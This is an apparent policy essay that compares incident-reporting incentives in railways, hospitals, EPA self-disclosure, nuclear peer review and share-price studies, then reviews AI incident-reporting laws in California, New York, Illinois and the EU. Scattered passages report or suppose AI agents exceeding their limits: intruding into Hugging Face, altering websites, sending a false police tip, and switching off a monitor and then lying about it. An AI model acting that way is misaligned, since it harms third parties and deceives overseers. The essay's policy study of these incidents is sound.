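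The crews at Site 2 gave up their anonymity when they told a supervisor, so protection from discipline must have persuaded them. The same is true of many other reports, because at the three sites with data, the railroad already knew who was involved in 44 percent of the reported events. It would not have known about the other 56 percent without the system, so confidentiality probably mattered more for those.

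Site 4 had by far the most reports and no measurable benefit. Ranney and colleagues found that some employees there seemed more interested in protection than in explaining what had happened, and the local union members did not help carry out fixes. Derailments caused by human error fell by 41 percent at Site 4, as much as at Site 1. But they also fell by 39 percent in parts of the same region without the reporting system, so the drop at Site 4 can't be attributed to the system. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison area, which makes their results less certain.

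Offering immunity can fill a database with reports that nobody learns from. An AI company that offered its engineers amnesty for any incident they reported might get hundreds of one-line reports. Site 4's managers and local union tried to get fuller accounts by requiring every member of a crew to report before any of them could receive protection. The national unions objected, and the site withdrew.

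Site 1 had the largest fall in derailments but still left the scheme, because it didn't trust the planned national database to protect the identities of the site and its employees. Safety gains alone may not keep a company in a scheme if it fears that outsiders will recognize it in the data.

### Trust, delay and feedback

By 2024 many more railroads had joined, but Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, could not show that the system reduced accidents overall. Participating railroads had lower accident rates in only some comparisons, and they differed from other railroads in ways the data couldn't account for. Reports fell by 64 percent when the pandemic cut train services in 2020. As of May 2024 the number of reports had not returned to its 2018 peak, even though more railroads were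 participating.

Confidentiality also slows the system. NASA holds each report for at least 30 days so that the railroad can't easily match it to a particular shift, and processing can take up to 90 days, though NASA can warn a railroad of urgent dangers within about five. A month's delay may be acceptable for a badly placed sign, but it would be far too long for a flaw in an AI model that millions of people use. A scheme for AI would therefore need a quick route for urgent reports, even if that made the reporter easier to identify.

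Most railroads kept poor records of what they did with the reports, so they had little to tell employees about the results. Metro-North, a commuter railroad near New York, was an exception. It hired a full-time manager for the system, showed all employees the de-identified data on an online dashboard, and sent managers out to answer questions. Its reporting rose above pre-pandemic levels while the national total remained below its peak. Metro-North is only one railroad, and Multer and colleagues chose it as an example of good practice, but its experience suggests that people report more when they can see what happens to their reports.

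A trial at one of the largest freight railroads supports the same conclusion. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found that staff doubted both that reports would stay confidential and that people who reported would be protected from discipline. The railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year and had planned this one to last 12 months. The evaluators concluded that trust grows as employees see that colleagues who report go unpunished and that reports lead to improvements. They spoke to the review teams and managers, not to a sample of the crews, so their conclusion is an informed opinion rather than a measured effect.

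The teams at that railroad also failed to share what they learned. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and changed the terminology at its own terminal. Its members thought other terminals probably had the same problem but didn't propose the change there.

In 2023, after a derailment released toxic gases in Ohio, the large freight railroads promised to join the confidential reporting system. Two and a half years later, none had fully joined, although BNSF and Norfolk Southern had begun trials (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The railroads complained that the system was cumbersome and no better than their own internal processes, according to CBS News. Unions reply that workers avoid company hotlines because they fear retribution (Fortune, 2024).

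In one dispute, the railroads wanted to limit protection for repeat offenders with a rule like aviation's. Their trade group described that rule as allowing discipline for anyone who reports the same violation twice in five years. The FAA's rule is more lenient. A pilot loses protection only if the FAA has found an earlier violation, and can otherwise report any number of mistakes. A rule that counted reports would penalize the employees who report most often.

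### Why hospitals still miss half the harm

Hospitals have had confidential reporting for years but still miss many harmful events. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded a set of harmful events that its own reviewers had identified among hospitalized Medicare patients. The hospitals had missed half of them. They investigated few of the events they did record, and even fewer led to improvements.

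The reasons staff gave for the gap mostly had little to do with fear. In 46 percent of the missed cases, they didn't consider the event to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. In another 20 percent, they couldn't distinguish the harm from the patient's illness, and in 16 percent there was no procedure for reporting it (OR Manager, 2025). These are the hospitals' own explanations, and few people would tell an inspector that they had kept quiet to avoid blame. But if the explanations are even roughly right, immunity would not have produced most of the missing reports, because staff hadn't recognized the events as harm they should report.

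AI developers are likely to have the same difficulty. An engineer who sees a model work around a broken tool may think it clever, while a colleague may think the model exceeded its limits. A developer could estimate how many incidents it misses by using the inspector general's method. Independent reviewers would read a random sample of logs and check how many of the incidents they found were already on record.

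Legal duties to report outside the hospital didn't work well either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 events that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to the authorities, and they reported five. This is a small number of events, but the hospitals knew about all of them.

It's unclear whether hospitals have improved. TechTarget reports progress, because the share of events missed was 86 percent in 2012 and 49 percent in 2025. But the earlier figure seems to cover only incident reporting systems, while the later one also counts events that hospitals detected in other ways. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* calls the new results similar to those of more than a decade earlier.

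### Protection for nurses and for hospitals

Denmark went further than most countries in protecting hospital staff. Since 2004, its law has required them to report harmful events and barred employers, health authorities and courts from punishing them for reporting. This should help a nurse who fears blame, but not one who doesn't recognize the harm. Only a check against patients' records can show what share of harm the staff report, so a rise in reports wouldn't be enough to show whether the law works.

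In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects safety analyses that hospitals send to a registered outside organization, so patients who sue generally can't obtain them. Ordinary medical records remain available to both sides. This protection evidently isn't enough to make hospitals investigate. Long after the law took effect, the inspector general found that they investigated few of the events they had recorded.

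From 2001, the University of Michigan's health system investigated possible errors, told patients what it had found, and offered an apology and compensation when its care had been at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and stays, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Liability costs also fell.

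This contradicts the fear that admitting mistakes must lead to more lawsuits. It doesn't prove that openness reduced lawsuits, because there was no comparison hospital and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. The program also combined disclosure with compensation, so an AI developer that only disclosed its incidents might not get the same result.

The Michigan results are most relevant to AI incidents that the affected people have already noticed. Michigan's patients usually knew that something had gone wrong, and some probably would have sued to find out what. The owner of a website that an AI agent has altered may not know about the change until the developer discloses it, so disclosure could lead to a claim that the owner would otherwise never have made.

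### A pilot's immunity and a company's

The aviation and railway schemes work mainly by protecting individuals, so they are better models for an AI company's engineers than for the company itself. Even for engineers, the aviation version would need changes. A regulator's waiver is valuable to pilots because the regulator can take away their licenses. AI engineers have no license to lose and are more likely to fear for their jobs. The railway version addresses that fear, but only because the railroads signed agreements not to discipline people who report. AI companies would have to make the same commitment, and most have no union to enforce it.

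The FAA's terms would also do little for an AI company. They exclude accidents, but a company most needs protection when its system has done real damage. They require five years without a violation, which a pilot can manage but a developer with millions of users might not. And they waive only the regulator's penalties, which are part of what a company could lose.

AI incident reports are also harder to de-identify than aviation reports. A report about an unnamed airline's confusing approach to an airport is still useful to every pilot who lands there. Multer and colleagues found that confidentiality was a weak point at smaller railroads, where coworkers can guess who wrote a report. There are so few frontier developers that a description of how a model failed may be enough for a competitor to recognize the model. Any AI incident exchange modeled on NASA's would have to decide how much of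 that description to remove. Without the model's name, businesses that use it may not realize that the warning applies to them.

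## Records of companies that disclose their own violations and breaches

An AI developer that discloses an incident admits a failure and may have to pay for it. Companies in other industries have also had to decide whether to disclose their own pollution, false accounts and stolen data. The best-studied record comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has offered lower fines since 1995 to companies that report their own violations.

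### What EPA offers

An EPA fine takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, such as the price of a filter it never installed, and adds a further amount as punishment. Under the audit policy, a company that reports its own violation can escape the punishment but still has to give up the savings. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, explains that companies could otherwise break a rule on purpose, confess, and keep the savings.

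To avoid the entire punitive part of the penalty, a company must have found the violation through an audit or another systematic check, reported it within 21 days and, in most cases, corrected it within 60. A company that found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions pays a quarter of the punitive part. EPA also promises not to ask routinely for audit reports and not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that act in good faith.

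The discount's exclusions would matter a great deal if a regulator copied them for AI. The discount doesn't cover violations that caused serious harm or that repeat a similar violation at the same site within three years. AI models often fail in the same way many times, so a developer could lose the discount after its first report. Violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring don't qualify either. If an AI law required developers to review their logs, they would get no discount for anything they found there.

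Few companies have used the policy. In Stafford's data on about 630,000 sites that handle hazardous waste, roughly one in 2,000 disclosed a violation in 2001. Inspectors visited 3 percent of the sites that year and found violations at about a third of them. Inspectors choose suspicious sites, so violations were probably rarer elsewhere. But even if only 3 percent of all sites had broken a rule, that would be about 19,000 sites, and only about 300 disclosed anything.

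### Which violations companies report

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed under the policy with some 20,000 that EPA pursued in its usual way between 1994 and 1999. Paperwork failures, such as not filing a form about a stored chemical, made up 92 percent of the disclosed violations and 17 percent of the others. The average fine that EPA proposed, before any discount, was $5,674 for disclosed violations, $17,800 for those it pursued through its own administrative process, and far higher for those it took to court.

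In one case that EPA publicized, the telephone company GTE admitted 600 violations at 314 sites. Of these, 511 were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. GTE had saved $52,264 by not filing the forms, and EPA waived a punitive fine of $2.38 million.

The GTE figures point to one explanation for the pattern. If x is the punitive share of the fine and p is the chance that EPA finds the violation anyway, a company that cares only about the fine should report when

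x > 1 − p

GTE's fine was 98 percent punitive, so reporting was worthwhile if EPA had more than about a 2 percent chance of finding out. For a factory that saved $500,000 by not installing a filter and faces a punitive fine of the same size, reporting would be worthwhile only if its chance of being caught were above 50 percent. Raising both parts of the fine by the same proportion would not change this threshold, which depends only on the punitive share.

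An AI developer may gain a lot by skipping a required safety test and releasing its model a month early. Suppose it earns $50 million from the early release and the punitive fine is $10 million. If a developer that confesses avoids the fine but still has to give up the $50 million, confessing saves it money only if its chance of being caught is above 83 percent. A policy copied from EPA's might therefore produce many reports of late documents and few of skipped tests.

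Pfaff and Sanchirico discuss several other explanations, including their earlier suspicion that companies confess to small violations to distract the regulator from large ones. Missing forms may be cheaper to find than leaks. A company that admits to illegal emissions risks a private lawsuit, whereas one that admits to a missing form and then files it usually doesn't. Some companies may also fix serious violations without telling anyone.

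EPA's own cases also complicate the comparison because they reflect what its inspectors look for. Paperwork failures may be a larger share of all violations than of the ones inspectors pursue. The policy also excludes violations involving serious harm, which must account for some of the gap. But disclosed violations mostly drew lower fines even when Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations of the same section of the same law, so the type of rule broken doesn't explain the whole gap.

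### Whether inspections prompt disclosure

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, examined whether enforcement pushes companies to use the policy. In an earlier version, *Turning Themselves In*, they found that facilities were more likely to disclose if EPA had recently inspected them or taken action against them, or if it had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

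In Stafford's results, a typical hazardous-waste site had about a 0.02 percent chance of disclosing a violation, and the chance was roughly twice as high if inspectors had visited in the previous five years. Fear of another visit is one explanation. Another is that inspectors go where they expect trouble, and sites with more violations have more to disclose. An inspection can also teach managers what to look for.

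Stretesky, in *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, reached the opposite conclusion. He compared 551 companies that had disclosed a violation with 551 randomly chosen from those EPA had caught. The companies that disclosed had received more than twice as many inspections per facility over the previous two years. But after he adjusted for company size, type of violation and other differences, one more inspection changed the odds of disclosing by only 4 percent, indistinguishable from no effect. Larger companies were much more likely to disclose.

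The choice of comparison group may explain much of the disagreement. EPA often catches violators by inspecting them, so the caught companies in Stretesky's sample may have been under more scrutiny than ordinary violators, which would hide an effect of inspections on disclosure. His sample also leaves out companies that neither disclosed their violations nor got caught, whose behavior a regulator most wants to change. Inspections probably encourage some disclosure, but none of these studies assigned inspections at random.

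Legal protection seems to increase disclosure only if it limits the penalty. Some US states grant immunity for violations that companies report and correct. Others grant a privilege, which keeps audit documents out of court. Stafford found that disclosure was about twice as likely in states with immunity, but no more likely in states with the privilege. An earlier version of Short and Toffel's paper shows the same pattern, with somewhat weaker evidence for immunity. A privilege may still lead companies to audit more, since they can keep the results to themselves. This suggests that protecting an AI developer's internal investigations from lawsuits might improve its self-audits without producing more self-reports.

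Other companies' behavior may also matter. *Coming Forward* (2008) followed more than 2,500 listed US companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected earnings they had misreported. Companies were more likely to do so under informal social pressure from others in their industry, and less likely in response to formal sanctions. But companies in the same industry may share accounting problems, which could also explain a run of corrections. If companies do influence each other, the first AI developers to publish their incidents may make it easier for the rest to publish theirs. However, the study covered thousands of companies, and there are only a few frontier AI developers, so two that keep quiet could lead the others to do the same.

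The sanctions result seems to contradict Short and Toffel's. One possible reason is that EPA's policy offers a company under threat a published reduction in penalties, while a company that corrects its accounts can't be sure what it will gain by confessing. Threats may also work less well than scrutiny by regulators. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short and Toffel found this when they later studied whether companies keep their promises to police themselves.

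Like the companies most likely to use EPA's policy, AI developers are large and employ compliance staff and lawyers. But they have no long history of routine inspections, and such a history may be what makes a discount on penalties attractive.

### What happens after a disclosure

A company that reports itself may also hope that the regulator will leave it alone afterward. EPA has never promised this, and its inspectors disagree about how to treat such companies. One told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that had disclosed a violation. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a company that makes one mistake is probably making others.

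In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), Toffel and Short matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that hadn't but were in the same industries and had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. After disclosing, facilities received 17 percent fewer air-pollution inspections than those that hadn't disclosed. They also had 20 percent fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, or about 0.35 fewer a year from a starting average of 1.7.

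Facilities with clean records accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Their releases fell by 23 percent, while those of facilities with recent violations fell by only 7 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Stafford also found that inspections fell after a disclosure, but the two studies disagree about who benefited.

| Study | Change in inspections for facilities with clean records | Change for facilities with recent violations |
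|---|---|---|
| Stafford (hazardous waste) | Yearly chance fell from 1.57% to 0.12% | Yearly chance fell from 15.33% to 0.08% |
| Toffel and Short (air pollution) | 23% fewer | No measurable change |

If Stafford is right, a company with a bad record could largely avoid inspection for a year by disclosing a missing form. Toffel and Short's results are more reassuring, since inspectors reduced their scrutiny only where releases also fell. Their estimate is probably the better guide, because they matched facilities closely and followed them for up to five years, while Stafford relied on very few disclosures and looked only at the following year.

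Matching doesn't rule out selection, though. A facility may disclose because a new manager takes safety seriously, and its releases would then fall even if disclosing had no effect. The facilities also reported their own releases, so those that inspectors visited less often may have recorded less. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) kept the main conclusion that self-reporting can identify companies that police themselves well. An AI regulator could use disclosures this way only if it had an independent record of each developer's past conduct, which EPA had from years of inspections.

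### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within a year the US companies that ran nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect all the plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based largely on interviews and industry documents, describes how the institute worked. The title refers to a belief the companies came to share, that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

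The institute sends a team, including staff borrowed from other companies, to watch a plant's operators at work. The team discusses its criticisms with the managers and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Neither the report nor the rating is public. But once a year the institute's president showed the assembled chief executives how every company had scored, so those with poor ratings had to sit among their peers while everyone saw the results.

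The ratings also affect what companies pay for insurance. The plants' owners insure their property through a mutual company they own together, which takes the institute's evaluations into account. Federal law also requires every reactor operator to contribute to compensation after a very large accident. A careless company can therefore cost its competitors money as well as damage their reputations.

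Peer pressure alone was sometimes too weak. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the company's management, and the top executives soon left. Rees concludes that the institute's authority depended partly on the regulator behind it.

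Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. Every company that ran a plant had joined the institute, so the drop can't be explained by safer companies choosing to join, but there was also no comparison group. Shutdowns might have fallen anyway, because the regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners lost money on each shutdown. The institute probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody can say how much.

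Some of these conditions exist in AI. There are few frontier developers, their chief executives know each other, and a bad incident at one may bring stricter rules for all. But in the 1980s most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by showing other operators how they worked. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from a rival might learn far more about a company than how it handles incidents.

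Insurance is also a weak incentive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that most AI agent risk is covered, but not priced, by policies that insurers wrote for other purposes, so a developer with poor practices may pay no more than a careful one. It suggests a mutual insurer for frontier developers, which could give them a financial interest in each other's safety. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and notes common objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology, including that AI changes faster and people disagree more about its risks. Evaluators at a nuclear plant could agree on what a well-run control room looks like, but AI developers would first have to agree on what to rate.

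Confidentiality meant that managers could be franker with evaluators, but also that people living near a plant couldn't see its rating. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to withhold safety reports that the institute had voluntarily given it. AI developers could reasonably want similar protection, but the public would then have to trust their industry group's own account of whether its members were improving.

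### Publicity that companies can't avoid

Governments can also publish a company's failures without its consent. A 2010 US law required mining companies to include their safety records in their financial filings. The records were already on a government website, so the law mainly changed who was likely to see them. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with mines whose owners didn't, before and after the change.

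Safety citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by about 13 percent at the affected mines, relative to the others. Output per worker also fell slightly, which suggests that at least some of the improvement came at the expense of productivity. Share prices and mutual funds' holdings indicated that investors had become more aware of safety. The main rival explanation is that companies with public investors differ from private ones. A coal mine explosion had killed 29 people a few months before the law passed, and large listed companies may have responded to it more strongly than small private ones.

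Investors could see in a mining company's filings how many citations government inspectors had issued under common rules. AI companies have no comparable official record to include in their filings, and they rarely mention specific incidents in them. If they were required to publish "safety incidents", each company would decide for itself what to count.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) provides stronger evidence that publicity changes behavior. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Employers just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, except that only those above it got a press release, so selection is a much smaller problem than in the EPA studies.

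After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. Johnson calculated that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement. The results suggest that employers mainly worried about how their own workers would respond, for instance by demanding better conditions.

AI developers' staff have some power of this kind, since skilled researchers can leave for a competitor. But factory workers who read about a neighboring plant worry about being injured themselves, while an AI incident often harms people outside the company. The press releases also concerned violations that inspectors had found. If an AI regulator publicized incidents regardless of whether the developer had reported them, the publicity would hurt developers that confessed as well as those that got caught. The regulator could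 avoid this by naming only the companies that failed to report.

*Whose Risks Count?* cites some direct evidence from AI, a case in which providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. The audit tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that they made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women. The companies had a strong reason to act because anyone could repeat the test and see whether they had improved, but outsiders can't easily repeat an incident inside a developer's own systems.

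### Share prices after cyberattacks

A cyberattack is a closer match for that kind of incident, since the company often learns of it first and investors may never find out. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that US-listed companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent after a company disclosed an attack and by about 3.6 percent in the month when outsiders revealed one.

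If the whole difference between the 0.7 and 3.6 percent share price losses were due to who broke the news, a company that cared only about its share price should disclose whenever it saw more than about a 19 percent chance of exposure (0.7 divided by 3.6). But Amir and colleagues think that managers withhold the more severe attacks, which would have hurt the share price more even if disclosed. Some of the 3.6 percent loss is therefore due to the severity of the attacks rather than a penalty for hiding them. The data also can't include attacks that nobody ever revealed, and staying silent about those may not have hurt the share price.

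Amir and colleagues also estimated from the price falls that companies disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that one has happened. This fits economic theory's prediction that many disclosures will come when a secret is already close to getting out.

Disclosure can harm a company even when it has done nothing wrong. *Moral* (Today's General Counsel, 2019) describes a study of companies that the US securities regulator investigated for financial fraud between 2002 and 2005. The share prices of those that disclosed the investigation fell, and their chief executives often lost their jobs, even when the regulator later closed the case without taking action. Companies may have been more likely to disclose the investigations that worried them most, so disclosure may not have caused all the damage. Still, the risk of being fired gives a chief executive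 a personal reason to keep quiet.

Investors in an AI developer might react differently from investors in a company that hackers attacked. A retailer that loses customer data can blame a criminal and still sell the same goods. When an AI agent breaks into someone else's system, the fault is in the product, and investors may expect it to recur wherever customers use the product. But if they take the incident as a sign of how capable the model is, the share price might barely move. We can't infer from the cyberattack figures which reaction is more likely.

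## What AI laws and reporting schemes require and promise

A US company that pollutes can look up roughly how much money it will save by reporting itself to the EPA, but AI developers have had their own reporting rules only since 2025. Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents, though two of the state laws don't take effect until January 2027. In October 2026 the US federal government also began asking for reports, and industry groups and researchers have proposed voluntary schemes.

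### Four reporting laws

The three state laws share a definition that comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
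- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

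The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy this definition almost word for word. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds details for developers that sign it.

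| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware, under the code |
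| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
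| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code allows two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

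Lawyers disagree about when the Illinois reporting duty starts. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed act, gives January 1, 2027 as the act's effective date. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists the reporting duty as starting a year later. The version the state Senate passed delays safety frameworks and audits until 2028 but sets no separate date for incident reports, so the reporting duty seems more likely to start in 2027.

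The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available up to August 2026. It found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What falls below the threshold

Three of the four state triggers require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer. The 20 incomplete visa applications from Anthropic's model injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so California's law didn't require the company to report them unless the model also deceived Anthropic. California officials found that even the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

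The fourth trigger also depends on the developer's own judgment. If a model switches off a monitor and then denies it, the developer has to decide whether this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that concludes the model was merely overeager to finish a task does not have to report the incident under this trigger.

One argument for a high threshold is that a flood of harmless reports would take a lot of work to process and could hide the dangerous ones. But developers can then choose whether to disclose incidents below the threshold. Partly for this reason, Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, discuss voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. The state laws offer developers little in return for voluntary disclosure. California encourages voluntary reports of critical incidents involving less powerful models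 but doesn't mention near misses.

GovAI would expand the mandatory rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. The state laws already cover some of these incidents, since their reporting forms must include a question about internal use, but only if the incidents meet the high threshold.

### What silence costs under these laws

The state laws fine developers for failing to report an incident, but not for the incident itself. A developer that reports on time therefore pays nothing under these laws unless its report reveals another violation, such as failing to follow its own published safety framework. That violation can bring a separate fine, and none of the three laws guarantees a lower fine for a developer that reported it.

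This resembles the economists' recommendation of a low penalty for reporting and a higher one for silence, but $1 million is very little for a large developer. Suppose a confidential report costs $100,000 in staff and legal time. If the fine for silence is $1 million and nothing else is at stake, reporting saves money when the chance of detection is above 10 percent. Now suppose the developer would also face $3 million in lawsuits if the incident became known, whether through its own report or through detection. Reporting would cost $3.1 million and silence would cost $4 million multiplied by the chance of detection, so reporting would save money only if that chance were above about 78 percent.

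The European maximum fine is 3 percent of annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Even a 1 percent chance of that fine has an expected cost of $6 million, which is more than the cost of reporting. Regulators may fine far less than the maximum, though, and the fine doesn't apply if the incident doesn't count as serious.

Confidentiality removes only some of the risk of reporting. The state exemptions stop journalists and competitors from obtaining a report through a public records request, but an injured person can still demand the developer's own records in a lawsuit. California also lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. In Illinois the report goes straight to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the fines. Pilots refused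 to send their reports to an agency that could penalize them, which is why NASA receives them.

All frontier developers must report critical incidents, but the fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, to make it riskier for developers to stay silent. Developers may not punish safety staff for telling certain authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. In the earlier example, where ten employees know of an incident, raising each one's chance of telling an outsider from 2 to 5 percent would raise the chance that at least one does from about 18 to about 40 percent. But these rules cover only staff whose jobs deal with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who reveals an ordinary unauthorized action may have to rely on other laws. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

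Large developers in both states must also let safety staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern and share the concerns with directors every quarter. These rules make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning, and the railway evidence suggests that updates like these encourage people to report.

### Rules that can discourage looking

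All four deadlines depend on when the developer learns of an incident. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company noticed it in late September, according to Hoefer. If that had been a critical incident, California's 15-day period would have started in September. Hoefer reports that police criticized the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, but a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't limit how long detection takes.

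Under the New York and Illinois laws, the 72-hour reporting period starts once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. It can still avoid learning the facts, though. A short deadline may make this more tempting, because staff who open an ambiguous log may have to involve lawyers within three days.

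The safety frameworks have the opposite effect. Large developers in California must publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents, and they face a fine of up to $1 million if they break their own rules. A company that has promised to review its agents' logs every week risks a fine if it stops. But companies write these rules themselves, and one that commits only to "appropriate monitoring" is much less likely to break them. The fine may therefore lead cautious lawyers to remove the most useful details.

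The states also require large developers to send summaries, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer that makes few assessments has little to summarize, although its framework must describe how it assesses this risk.

GovAI proposes two rules that would make it harder for developers to stay ignorant of their own incidents. One would specify what data developers have to preserve, so a company couldn't discard logs that might reveal an incident. The other would require more reliable agent attribution, which means tracing an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it. The owner of a website damaged by an agent could then find out whose model did it. Incidents would be more likely to be detected whether or not the developer searched its own records, so the developer would have more reason to find them first.

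### Audits that the law requires

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent firm every year to check the developer's compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and not take copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general.

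The audit doesn't directly check whether the developer has reported its incidents, because that duty is in a different part of the act. But an auditor can check whether the developer carried out the searches it promised in its framework, which would be valuable if the promises were specific.

Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year. Gujarat had the same arrangement before the experiment, when auditors hid most violations. Illinois has adopted none of the remedies tested there, such as random assignment, a central pool of fees or repeat checks.

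An honest audit can also expose the developer to a fine, because the auditor has to describe any material departure from the framework and the attorney general can use that description to start a case. This gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Both may be right, since a competent firm can check whether a company followed a written procedure but will find it harder to judge whether the procedure was good. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

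California considered a similar duty in an earlier draft of its law. Annual audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of that draft, *SB 53*. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

### The federal steps of October 2026

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force, at its first formal meeting, put Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents.

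No federal statute yet fines developers for ignoring this demand. They may still comply because the government is a large customer and can create other difficulties for them. But if reports go to a defense official, developers that want military contracts might be reluctant to describe their failures to a possible buyer.

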